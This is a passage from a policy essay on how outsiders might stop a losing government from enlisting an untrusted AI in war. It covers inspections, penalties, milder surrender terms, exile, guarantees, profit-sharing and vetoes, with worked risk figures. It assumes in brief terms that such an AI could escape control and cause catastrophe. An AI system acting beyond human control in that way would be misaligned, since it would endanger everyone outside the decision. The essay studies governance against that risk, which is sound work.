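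If AI projects become hard to sabotage covertly, deterrence would have to rely on missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable. Some RAND researchers therefore prefer other approaches. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want countries to become more resilient. Better protection for hospitals and power grids would limit the harm from some AI attacks, whoever launched them, even if nobody detected the cabinet's decision in time.

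### Finding out whether a rival has accepted

All these schemes depend on detection, which can fail. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a state may miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but those counts may reveal little about better algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

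False accusations weaken deterrence because a faction that refuses the AI may suffer the penalty anyway. If the probability of this is *f*, accepting the AI raises the faction's expected penalty by only (*r* − *f*)*S*. In the running example, where the chance of detection is 50 percent, a 20 percent chance of false accusation raises the penalty needed for deterrence from 4.0 to 6.7 million life-equivalents. If innocent and guilty factions were equally likely to be accused, no penalty would deter a faction from accepting.

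Inspections could reduce both kinds of mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja mention devices that confirm where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips used for large training runs should occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the run. This would help enforce limits on training the most powerful models, but it would not reveal what a government does with a finished one.

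To check the cabinet's promise, inspectors would have to establish that the model was not running on the country's military networks, which a country at war least wants foreigners to inspect. They would also have to work faster than nuclear inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state needs time to turn the material into a weapon. The cabinet could connect its AI in a day, and a month is nearly half the time the cabinet has left.

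Governments could agree on inspections before a war, but they may have little reason to submit to them. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to open their data centres. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to detect the violations it would threaten to punish. A state could make a different threat, for example to restrict trade until its rival let inspectors in. MIRI would prefer governments to limit an earlier step, either the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. Such limits would not affect models that already exist.

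### Joint restraint and antitrust law

Companies that want to restrain one another face a different obstacle, because the law often forbids competitors to agree on how hard they compete. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google sued the companies in federal court in California. They say the companies made an illegal agreement that will reduce the value of subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

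*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself. They object to substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", as the complaint puts it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement can support the subscribers because it may suggest early coordination, but it can also support the companies because it describes a prisoner's dilemma that puts any company showing restraint alone at a serious disadvantage.

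Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and public statements of support may not amount to one. If they did prove it, the companies might not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as protection against unsafe buildings. The Court held that defendants cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

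An economist would compare the losses. Suppose a slowdown costs 100 million subscribers $100 each, or $10 billion in all. At $10 million per life, the slowdown would be worth that price if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about one in 8 million. The subscribers' lawyer also talks about extinction, but argues that private agreements between profit-making companies are the wrong way to prevent it. That objection has some merit, since companies could use safety as a cover for an ordinary cartel. A government that approved the terms could guard against this.

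Antitrust law does not stop governments from making treaties, so it would not prevent an arms-control agreement between the cabinet and its neighbour. But it could affect the cabinet's supplier. If several developers agreed never to provide untrusted AI to a country at war, a customer they refused might call the agreement an illegal boycott.

### Experiments with a shared disaster

Even without legal obstacles, groups often fail to prevent a disaster that would hurt all their members. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a climate change game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues used to test this in 2008. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance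 of losing their remaining money, depending on the version of the game.

Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that many groups missed the target only narrowly. These groups gave away much of their money without reducing their risk.

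A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. The groups that failed at 10 percent therefore did better than they would have by succeeding. The failures at 90 percent are more worrying, because half of the groups failed even though success was in every player's interest. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which groups did better when players could share their mood and expectations, though the messages did not sway the committed free riders.

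In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied what happens when nobody knows how much effort is enough. Each of ten players could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed also paid 5 cents to each player. In one version, everyone lost €15 if the group missed a target of 150 chips. In another, the target was a random number from 100 to 200, drawn after the players had contributed.

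With a known target, a player whose chip completes the 150 saves €15 by spending €1. With the uncertain target, once the group has given its 100 cheap chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That chip costs the player €1 and returns an expected 15 cents from the lower risk, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays. The giver therefore loses money on a chip that brings the ten players €2 in total.

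Most groups that knew the target avoided the disaster. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes this research as showing that when the target is uncertain, cooperation collapses and disaster is almost certain. An uncertain target still produces more cooperation than no target at all.

The danger from untrusted AI resembles the version of Barrett and Dannenberg's game with an uncertain target. Nobody knows how capable a model has to be, or how many governments have to enlist one, before control is lost. An agreement may therefore work better if it sets a simple limit, such as keeping AI systems off the networks that control weapons, even though the limit is somewhat arbitrary. But all the players in the game had the same amount to lose and could make the same contribution. Here, the cabinet would have to accept defeat, while most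 other governments would only have to go without something they do not urgently need.

### The 1963 test ban

Governments have sometimes agreed to stop endangering outsiders. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout from earlier tests had drifted around the world, and people with no say in them had inhaled it and eaten it in their food.

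The governments' own citizens had also been eating fallout. In the late 1950s, American scientists found rising levels of radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth, and mothers marched against the tests. When President Kennedy presented the test ban treaty on television, he asked Americans to care about every child fallout might harm, including children born long after his viewers had died. He was appealing to concern for outsiders, but fallout was already a domestic issue because Americans feared for their own children's health.

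The treaty also required little sacrifice and was easy to verify. The three governments could go on testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty banned only tests that could be observed from outside a country. Aircraft and ground stations could detect radioactive debris from an atmospheric test thousands of miles away, so a violation was likely to be caught. Negotiations for a complete ban had stalled over inspections, which were needed because underground explosions could be mistaken for earthquakes. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Moscow would allow no more than three.

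France and China, which were still building their arsenals, refused to sign. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its tests in the Pacific, and the Court asked France to avoid causing fallout on their territory while the case continued. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and kept testing, but moved its tests underground after 1974. China held its last atmospheric test in 1980. The countries that were furthest behind were the slowest to stop atmospheric tests, which is a bad sign for an agreement that must restrain a losing government.

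The treaty's allowance for underground tests suggests a more promising agreement, one that permits restricted AI and bans only unrestricted AI. In an earlier example, the cabinet could use a restricted AI that only drafts plans, with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, or an unrestricted one with a 2 percent risk. Removing the restrictions gains the country only about 60,000 life-equivalents, because the restricted version already provides much of the help. If violations have a 50 percent chance of being detected, a penalty of about 120,000 life-equivalents would be enough to keep the restrictions in place. That penalty is little more than 2 percent of the loss from defeat, and keeping the restrictions would spare the world about 150 million expected deaths. However, inspectors would have to tell whether an officer or the AI was giving the orders, which is much harder to detect from a distance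 than fallout.

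## Making defeat less costly

Penalties discourage a faction from accepting the AI by making acceptance worse. Milder terms of surrender also discourage acceptance, because a country with less to lose from defeat has less reason to gamble on the AI to avoid it.

### How mild defeat would have to be

Solving the threshold formula for *D* instead of *c* gives the loss from defeat at which the faction is indifferent between refusing and accepting:

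*D* = *cC* / (*q* − *q*′ + *cq*′)

In the running example, at a 1 percent risk, the break-even loss from defeat is 0.5/0.501, or about 1 million life-equivalents. The country would currently lose 5 million if defeated, so that loss would have to fall by four-fifths before refusal served the country better.

This assumes that the country would get the milder terms even if it used the AI and lost. If the neighbour offered them only to a cabinet that refused the AI, a country that accepted the AI and was defeated would still lose 5 million. Its expected loss from accepting would be 0.5 + 0.495 = 0.995 million. Refusing carries a 60 percent chance of defeat, so refusal would be better if the loss from defeat after refusing were less than 0.995/0.6, or about 1.7 million. The table shows how small that loss must be, in millions of life-equivalents, at several levels of risk.

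| Chance of catastrophe | Milder terms after any defeat | Milder terms only after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.019% | 0.019 | 0.85 |

The condition matters most when the AI is fairly safe, which is also when penalties have to be largest. If the loss from defeat after a refusal were less than 0.83 million, the country would do better to refuse even an AI that posed no risk. A victor could check the condition fairly easily by searching the command centre and questioning the officers. But harsher terms for a country whose cabinet had accepted would punish 50 million people for a decision a few ministers made in secret. Applying the condition only to the treatment of those ministers would be fairer.

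The neighbour could not achieve the whole cut by giving back what it takes. It gains only 2 million of the 5 million the country loses, so returning all of it would leave a loss of 3 million and a private threshold of 3.0 percent. The remaining loss includes deaths, purges and exile, many of which bring the neighbour little benefit, so it may be willing to forgo them for little in return. The Allies made a concession of this kind when Japan surrendered in 1945. Emperor Hirohito wanted to end the war partly to preserve the imperial house, and the Allies let him stay as a figurehead, though they could have changed their minds once Japan had disarmed.

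### Why losing leaders gamble

A minister may care more about his own fate than about the terms for his country. If he cares only about survival, the victor would have to cut his chance of execution after defeat from 90 percent to about 2 percent before he would refuse a 1 percent risk. If the victor protected him only if he refused, 16 percent would be low enough.

Political scientists call the behaviour of such leaders *gambling for resurrection*. Suppose a government can make peace now by giving up one province, or fight on with a 20 percent chance of losing nothing and an 80 percent chance of losing three. Fighting on would lose the country 2.4 provinces on average. A president whose opponents will hang him for losing even one province fights on anyway, because that gives him a 20 percent chance of survival and peace gives him none.

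Downs and Rocke (1994) analysed the problem formally in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. A head of state knows much more about a foreign intervention than the public does, so the public has to judge partly by results. Punishing leaders who lose wars discourages them from starting foolish ones, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue.

In *Fighting for Survival* (2000), Goemans tested the idea by comparing democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which are partly repressive and exclude much of the population from power. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose office and be exiled, imprisoned or killed after moderate defeats as well as disastrous ones. Wars that such regimes were losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans added case studies of Germany, Russia, France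 and Britain in the First World War, and argued that mixed regimes sometimes increase their demands after learning they will probably lose.

According to *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008), about 8 percent of leaders who left office in a regular manner suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those removed by irregular means such as a coup. A minister who considered all these fates as bad as extinction would have a threshold of 4 percent in the first case and 43 percent in the second. These thresholds exaggerate the difference somewhat, because exile can be comfortable.

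Fear of punishment may also affect whether leaders go to war at all. Alexandre Debs and Goemans argued in 2010 that a leader makes concessions more readily when the outcome of a dispute has little effect on whether he keeps office and when losing office is not too painful. Their model correctly predicted which kinds of non-democratic government were more likely to go to war. Chiozza and Goemans likewise argue that leaders who expect to be removed by force have little to lose and much to gain from an international conflict. The danger of losing office doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make leaders start conflicts, since secure leaders start more of them than insecure ones.

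Prorok (2013) studied civil wars fought between 1980 and 2010 and found that leaders held responsible for a war were less likely to end it or make concessions, and more likely to be punished if it went badly. A losing country might therefore become safer if it replaced its ministers with people who had not started the war, provided the old ministers could leave without fear.

The finding about mixed regimes did not hold in data on 77 wars between states. Partly democratic losers fought for about as long as full autocracies did, once terrain, military strategy and other influences were taken into account. In the same data, wars that followed a large shift in the balance of power were much harder to settle, probably because the declining side feared what its rival would demand later. A cabinet with that fear might enlist the AI even if every minister were assured of a comfortable exile.

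The leaders in this research who prolonged wars sacrificed soldiers and civilians, but unlike leaders deciding whether to enlist an untrusted AI, they were not risking the lives of everyone on Earth, including their own families. The evidence makes it likely that frightened ministers would take larger risks than their citizens would want, but it doesn't show how much larger.

### Exile and amnesty

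Every tool for making defeat less costly depends on someone keeping promises after the loser has given up its power. The next table compares these tools.

| Tool | Who promises what | Why the loser might believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exile | Another country promises the leaders a home and protection from extradition | The victor cannot reach them there |
| Amnesty | The victor promises not to prosecute | The victor needs the losers' cooperation, or its courts are independent |
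| Power-sharing | The victor promises posts in the government and army | The posts give the losers some means of defending the deal |
| Third-party guarantee | A stronger state promises to protect the losers after they disarm | Its troops are already there, and it has its own reasons to use them |
| Sharing the gains from AI | Companies or states promise part of their future profits | They sign a binding contract before anyone knows who will win |

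Exile used to be a dependable option for leaders who lost power. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, recalls that Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera, and Idi Amin of Uganda to a Saudi villa. Until 1998, leaders who had presided over mass atrocities went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders. Since then, they have been about six times less likely to do so. That year, governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile.

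Other things changed after 1998, but the timing fits Krcmaric's explanation well, because the gap opened between leaders who had committed atrocities and leaders who had not. Later events gave guilty leaders more reason to worry. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted exile in 2003 in Nigeria, which handed him over for trial three years later. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya stayed and fought until rebels killed him in 2011.

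Krcmaric calls the result a "justice dilemma". If leaders know that committing atrocities will rule out a safe retirement, some will commit fewer, but those who have already committed them will fight on. *The Justice Dilemma* develops the argument at book length. The political scientist Michael Gilligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2006. In Gilligan's model, a dictator about to fall would rather surrender to an international court than face his enemies at home, so the court does not prolong his rule. In practice, leaders have very rarely surrendered to such courts.

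A reviewer in The Foreign Service Journal (2021) accepts that prosecution may lengthen some wars, though it may also make them less violent. The reviewer still does not think governments should have to give up accountability. In a single case, a judge who weighed everyone's interests would let a few guilty ministers retire unpunished if that avoided even a 1 percent risk of extinction. But the ministers' victims would get no justice, and later leaders would learn that they could commit atrocities without losing their freedom.

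Safe retirement may also encourage aggression. Suppose a leader has an even chance of winning a war, values victory at 1 point, and would lose 2 points by going to prison after a defeat. The war is worth −0.5 points to him, so he keeps the peace. If he would instead lose only half a point by going into a comfortable exile, the war is worth 0.25 points, and he attacks.

An offer could avoid some of this harm by protecting ministers from punishment for losing the war but not for atrocities. This would help the cabinet in the example, which has merely lost to a stronger neighbour, but not leaders responsible for massacres, who may be the most willing to enlist an untrusted AI.

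A later government can also cancel an amnesty. In 1986 and 1987, Argentina passed laws that protected most officers of its former military regime from trial. Congress annulled the laws in 2003, and courts later convicted hundreds of people. An amnesty doesn't bind foreign courts either. Exile is more credible because it doesn't depend on the victor keeping a promise, though it does depend on the host country keeping one.

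Neither tool works unless it covers everyone able to connect the AI. If the ministers fly out and the generals stay behind, the generals can still connect it. Justice in Conflict's *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* (2011) warned of a similar problem in Libya, where removing Gaddafi would not guarantee an end to atrocities because the rebels might commit their own. A minister with a safe villa may also become too willing to accept surrender terms that 50 million citizens would have to live with.

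### Guarantees for people who disarm

Citizens need a promise about how the victor will treat them, and the victor can easily break it. Goemans gives the example of the 1938 Munich crisis, when Hitler promised that the Sudetenland would be his last demand. The region contained Czechoslovakia's main border defences, so once the country had given it up, it could not hold Hitler to his word. Germany invaded the rest of the country in March 1939. If the threat of using the AI persuades the neighbour to offer good terms, giving up the AI would leave the cabinet in much the same position.

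Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied how 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended. Only 20 percent of civil wars ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. The two sides in a civil war often agreed on the issues. Seventeen of the wars had formal negotiations, and 94 percent of these produced at least a draft ceasefire. Walter argues that talks failed because a settlement required the sides to disband their separate armies, after which neither could enforce the deal or survive an attack. Negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise.

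A country that loses a war to another state normally keeps an army and a border, which makes peace less frightening. But the neighbour in the example plans to install a friendly government, which would command whatever army remained. The cabinet's supporters would then be almost as exposed as the losers of a civil war. Posts in the new government would help them only if they could keep those posts. Walter finds that promises to share power are also believable only when an outsider enforces them.

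Walter says that the guarantee is credible only if the guarantor has its own interest in keeping its word and enough force to punish whoever breaks the deal. The guarantor should also show its resolve, for instance by stationing troops at borders or ammunition depots. In Angola, the UNITA rebels refused to start disbanding until 12,000 United Nations peacekeepers were in place. Ukraine accepted much less in 1994, when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. None of them stationed troops there to back the assurances, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. A government deciding whether to give up an AI will probably remember this.

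Walter's finding that talks with outside guarantees always succeeded may overstate what guarantees achieve, because outside powers are more willing to offer them when they think both sides already want to settle. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* also questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary. El Salvador's war ended in 1992 with only a small United Nations mission to observe the settlement. The government halved its army and replaced the police forces the rebels feared, and the rebels became a political party that won the presidency in 2009.

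An imperfect guarantee can still change the cabinet's decision. Suppose the neighbour offers terms on the condition that the cabinet refuses the AI. The country would lose 1 million life-equivalents under those terms, or 5 million, as before, if the neighbour broke its promise. At a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, refusal is better for the country if the chance of betrayal is below about 16 percent. Persuading the cabinet may be harder than this suggests. Walter observes that even a disarmament plan that is 95 percent safe often seems too dangerous to the people who would have to disarm.

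### Sharing the gains from AI

When rivals compete over AI itself, the loser may miss out on enormous wealth. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits to benefit humanity. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of the world's annual output. It would owe 1 percent of profits between that level and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent of world output, and 50 percent of profits above that.

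In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion a year. If the company had only a 1 percent chance of such success when it signed, the promise would have cost it an expected $649 million in present value, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Companies may therefore be willing to sign early, while success still looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that sharing the money internationally would reduce hostile competition between countries, but they worry that companies would use loopholes or creative accounting to avoid paying, or refuse to pay.

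*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a windfall clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Losing matters less to a company if the winner will share its profits, so the clause lowers enmity and makes cutting corners on safety less tempting. In this model, companies have no reason to abandon the clause in the middle of the race, and they often become more willing to accept a strong version as they learn their position in the race. The model allows only one winner and one chance to negotiate.

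Companies could share technology as well as money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories competing for a commercial prize. Each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all would advance together, and each would bear the full danger from its own research. But the public would still bear most of the losses from a catastrophe, and the published findings might help a losing government obtain a powerful AI of its own.

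States could make a similar bargain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to attract countries that are behind in AI by offering them a share of AI resources and technology. Under one of these proposals, an international body would certify countries that meet safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A country that expected to prosper under someone else's AI would have less reason to rush out its own.

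In the shooting war, though, these sums are far too small. If everyone got an equal share of the $488 billion each year, a country with 50 million of the world's 8 billion people would receive about $3 billion a year. At the 10 percent discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues use, that income is worth about $30 billion today. The required cut of 4 million life-equivalents, at $10 million each, is worth $40 trillion. Money from AI also cannot restore self-government.

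### Defeats that no promise can soften

Some victors intend to kill the people they defeat. Those people have no reason to believe a promise of mercy, and they may not trust an outside guarantor either. In 1993 the United Nations declared the Bosnian town of Srebrenica a safe area, and its defenders agreed to hand over weapons. Two years later Bosnian Serb forces took the town and murdered about 8,000 men and boys, and the Dutch peacekeepers stationed there failed to stop them.

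Other countries can still reduce the temptation to accept the AI by opening their borders. If the enemy means to kill half the population but half of the intended victims could escape, and exile were not itself a large loss, the country's threshold would fall from 26 to 13 percent. Other countries could do more by sending soldiers and weapons. If their help reduced the chance of defeat to 10 percent, as the AI would, the cabinet would gain nothing by also accepting the AI, unless the AI could reduce that chance further.

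## Giving outsiders a say in the decision

Liability, penalties and milder surrender terms change what the cabinet itself stands to gain or lose, but still let it ignore outsiders' losses. Another approach is to make those losses count in the decision. The ministers might come to care about them, or the law might require the agreement of someone who does.

### How much weight is enough

Let *w* be the weight that the cabinet gives to an outsider's loss, compared with the same loss to one of its own citizens. At *w* = 0 the cabinet ignores outsiders' losses, and at *w* = 1 it weighs them equally with citizens' losses. The cabinet should refuse the AI when *w* times the outsiders' expected loss from acceptance is larger than the country's expected gain.

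In the running example, accepting an AI with a 1 percent risk of causing extinction gains the country 2.005 million life-equivalents. Outsiders lose 0.01 × 7,950 = 79.5 million through the risk of extinction. The rival also becomes less likely to win the war, so its expected gain from conquest falls from 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 million to 0.99 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.198 million. That brings the outsiders' total loss to about 80.5 million, and the cabinet is indifferent when

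*w* = 2.005 / 80.5 ≈ 0.025

If the cabinet values a foreigner's life at more than one-fortieth of a citizen's, it should refuse.

So little concern for outsiders is enough because there are 159 of them for every citizen. If the cabinet gives each outsider 2.5 percent of a citizen's weight, those 159 people count as much as four extra citizens. The cabinet then counts a catastrophe as five times as bad, and its threshold falls from 5.1 to 1 percent. A company of 5,000 employees with losses in the same proportions would refuse at a weight of only one in 400,000.

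Refusing a safer AI takes more concern, because the country gains more from it and outsiders lose less.

| Chance of catastrophe | Weight at which the cabinet should refuse |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 27% |
| 0.019% | 99% |

These weights apply to each person, but sympathy seldom grows in proportion to the number of people at risk. A cabinet that gives each outsider 2.5 percent of the weight it gives a citizen would have to care as much about the outside world as about 199 million of its own citizens, four times the country's population. A law can require officials to multiply the risk by the number of people exposed, which ministers are unlikely to do by instinct.

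### Who would have to agree

A law can require ministers to get someone else's consent, even though it can't make them care about foreigners. The next table shows the highest risk various people would accept in the running example if they counted only the losses listed.

| Who must agree | Losses they count | Highest risk they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers who find defeat as bad as catastrophe | Their own | 56% |
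| The country's legislature | Its citizens' | 5.1% |
| An ally of 450 million people that would lose 1 million life-equivalents if the country fell | The ally's | 0.11% |
| An evaluator who applies the social threshold | Everyone's now alive | 0.019% |
| An official who also counts ten future generations | Everyone's, now and later | 0.0017% |
| A bystander country that the war does not affect | The bystander's | 0% |

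A legislature would restrain frightened ministers, but if its members consider only their own voters, they should still approve an AI with a 1 percent risk. Legislatures also have a mixed record of restraining governments. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the government needs parliament's consent to send armed forces into action abroad, and parliament has since approved almost every request. No law required David Cameron to ask the House of Commons about air strikes on Syria in 2013, but he did, lost by 285 votes to 272, and gave up the plan. Five years later Theresa May joined strikes on Syria without a vote. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to stop fighting after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 Barack Obama kept bombing Libya past the deadline, arguing that the strikes did not amount to "hostilities".

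An ally with a veto would probably be stricter, unless it faced the same threat. In 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt secretly agreed that neither Britain nor the United States would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the Trinity test, and gave up the veto in 1948. It had little reason to object in 1945 because it was also at war with Japan. Similarly, an ally that expects to be the neighbour's next victim, and would lose as much per person from defeat, has the same 5.1 percent threshold as the country it is supposed to restrain.

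A veto can also be too strict. At a 0.01 percent risk, the world as a whole gains if the cabinet accepts, but a bystander with a veto would refuse because it bears some of the danger and gets none of the benefit. The cabinet could pay the bystander to agree. Otherwise, the best veto holder is an ally that would lose something if the country were defeated but is not desperate to prevent that defeat.

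Independent evaluators don't need a stake in the war, but they need the power to stop the faction from enlisting the AI. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed a new drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, kept finding the safety evidence inadequate, and each objection restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Congress then changed the law so that companies had to wait for approval.

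Military evaluators usually have less power than Kelsey had. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, which Congress created in 1983, reports on whether new weapons work, but it cannot stop the department from buying them. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut its staff by about half. The losing cabinet can likewise overrule or dismiss its evaluators.

The law would also have to assign the burden of proof. Guesses at the AI's risk range from under 1 percent to more than 10, so nobody could show that it is below 0.019 percent, and a rule requiring such proof would amount to a ban. If the evaluators instead had to prove that the AI was dangerous, the same uncertainty would let the cabinet go ahead.

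### Officials who speak for future generations

People who are not yet born cannot consent. Philosophers dispute how much they count, but some governments have appointed officials to represent them. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created a Future Generations Commissioner, who may review whether a public body is considering the long-term effects of its work, demand information from it and make recommendations. The body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course, and in either case it must publish its reasons. The Commissioner cannot veto or delay a decision.

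According to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), the law covers 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers. The first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, carried out two formal reviews, one of public purchasing and one of the Welsh government. Her successor, Derek Walker, had not begun one by June 2026.

Walker told a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that the review power was his strongest but "not a strong power". Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes made a public body act. However, reviews are expensive, and ministers control the budget of a Commissioner who may need to criticise them. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future* (2026) recommends that the next government consider letting the Commissioner bring legal challenges and giving the Senedd control over the post's funding.

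Greater power can put such an office at risk. Two researchers told the committee that Israel's commissioner for future generations could delay legislation, and that this power eventually led to the post being abolished after a single term. A cabinet facing defeat would have a stronger motive to remove an official who stood in its way than an irritated peacetime legislature would.

In September 2024, governments at the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which they took note of a proposal for a special envoy. The envoy would argue for long-term thinking but could not block anything. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that a budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025. The United Nations' tracking page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold". Governments will review the declaration in 2028.

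Even a representative without a veto may have some influence. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment in which Kamijo and colleagues put students in groups of three and, in some groups, asked one member to act as a deputy for future generations. Those groups made more sustainable choices than groups without a deputy. A cabinet could likewise ask one minister to argue for outsiders, and it would not have to tell the enemy anything. But the students were not choosing between their successors and their own country's independence, so the result may not carry over.

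### Voting for people who cannot vote

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, tested whether voters would protect later groups who could never repay them. Groups of five took turns with a pool of 100 units. Each member could take up to 20, and a purely selfish player would always take the full 20. If a group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each turn there was an 80 percent chance that another group would follow.

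When each member chose alone, 68 percent took no more than a fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full, and none lasted until the fourth group. In another version, each of the five members proposed an amount and everyone received the median (middle) proposal. All 20 pools in this version survived for as long as the game continued.

Part of the reason is that a median vote needs only a majority of players to show restraint. Without a vote, one greedy player is enough to exhaust the pool. If each of five players has a 68 percent chance of showing restraint, all five do so only about 15 percent of the time, but at least three do so about 81 percent of the time. Voting also made people more restrained, raising the share who showed restraint from 68 to 88 percent, probably because they no longer feared that others would take what they left.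 At 88 percent, the chance of a restrained majority is about 99 percent.

Most of this protection disappeared when the vote bound only three members and the other two could take as much as they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 percent of pools survived 15 groups if the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 percent if it bound only three.

*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) describes a similar game with 415 people and a limit of 40 units. Groups stayed within the limit 17 percent of the time without voting and 88 percent with it. When players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, the figures were 23 and 85 percent. Uncertainty about the target had wrecked cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, so this result offers some hope for AI, where nobody knows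 the limit. But groups that did not vote did so badly even when they knew the limit that uncertainty could hardly have made them worse.

A cabinet vote would therefore have to bind everyone who could connect the AI. If a general or an intelligence chief has a separate copy of the model, restraint by a majority of ministers may achieve as little as it did in the partly binding version. The stakes in Balmford and colleagues' game were also very different, since players could earn at most an extra dollar and bore no grudge against the people they were protecting. Balmford and colleagues also note that cooperation can fall when voters elect representatives to decide for them, which is how most countries would make this decision.

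### Leaders who need fewer people

Voters can restrain a leader only if the leader needs their support. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues based a theory of politics on this dependence in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) and developed it further in the book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call the supporters a leader needs to stay in office the *winning coalition*. It may include millions of voters in a democracy but only a few generals and officials in a dictatorship.

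In their example, a leader could spend $1,000 on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the winning coalition has 10 members, the leader can instead give them $100 each, which they prefer. If it has 100 members, each would get only $10, so they prefer the public good. A coalition of 50 would value the two options equally. A leader with a small coalition therefore has reason to neglect most of the country's own people.

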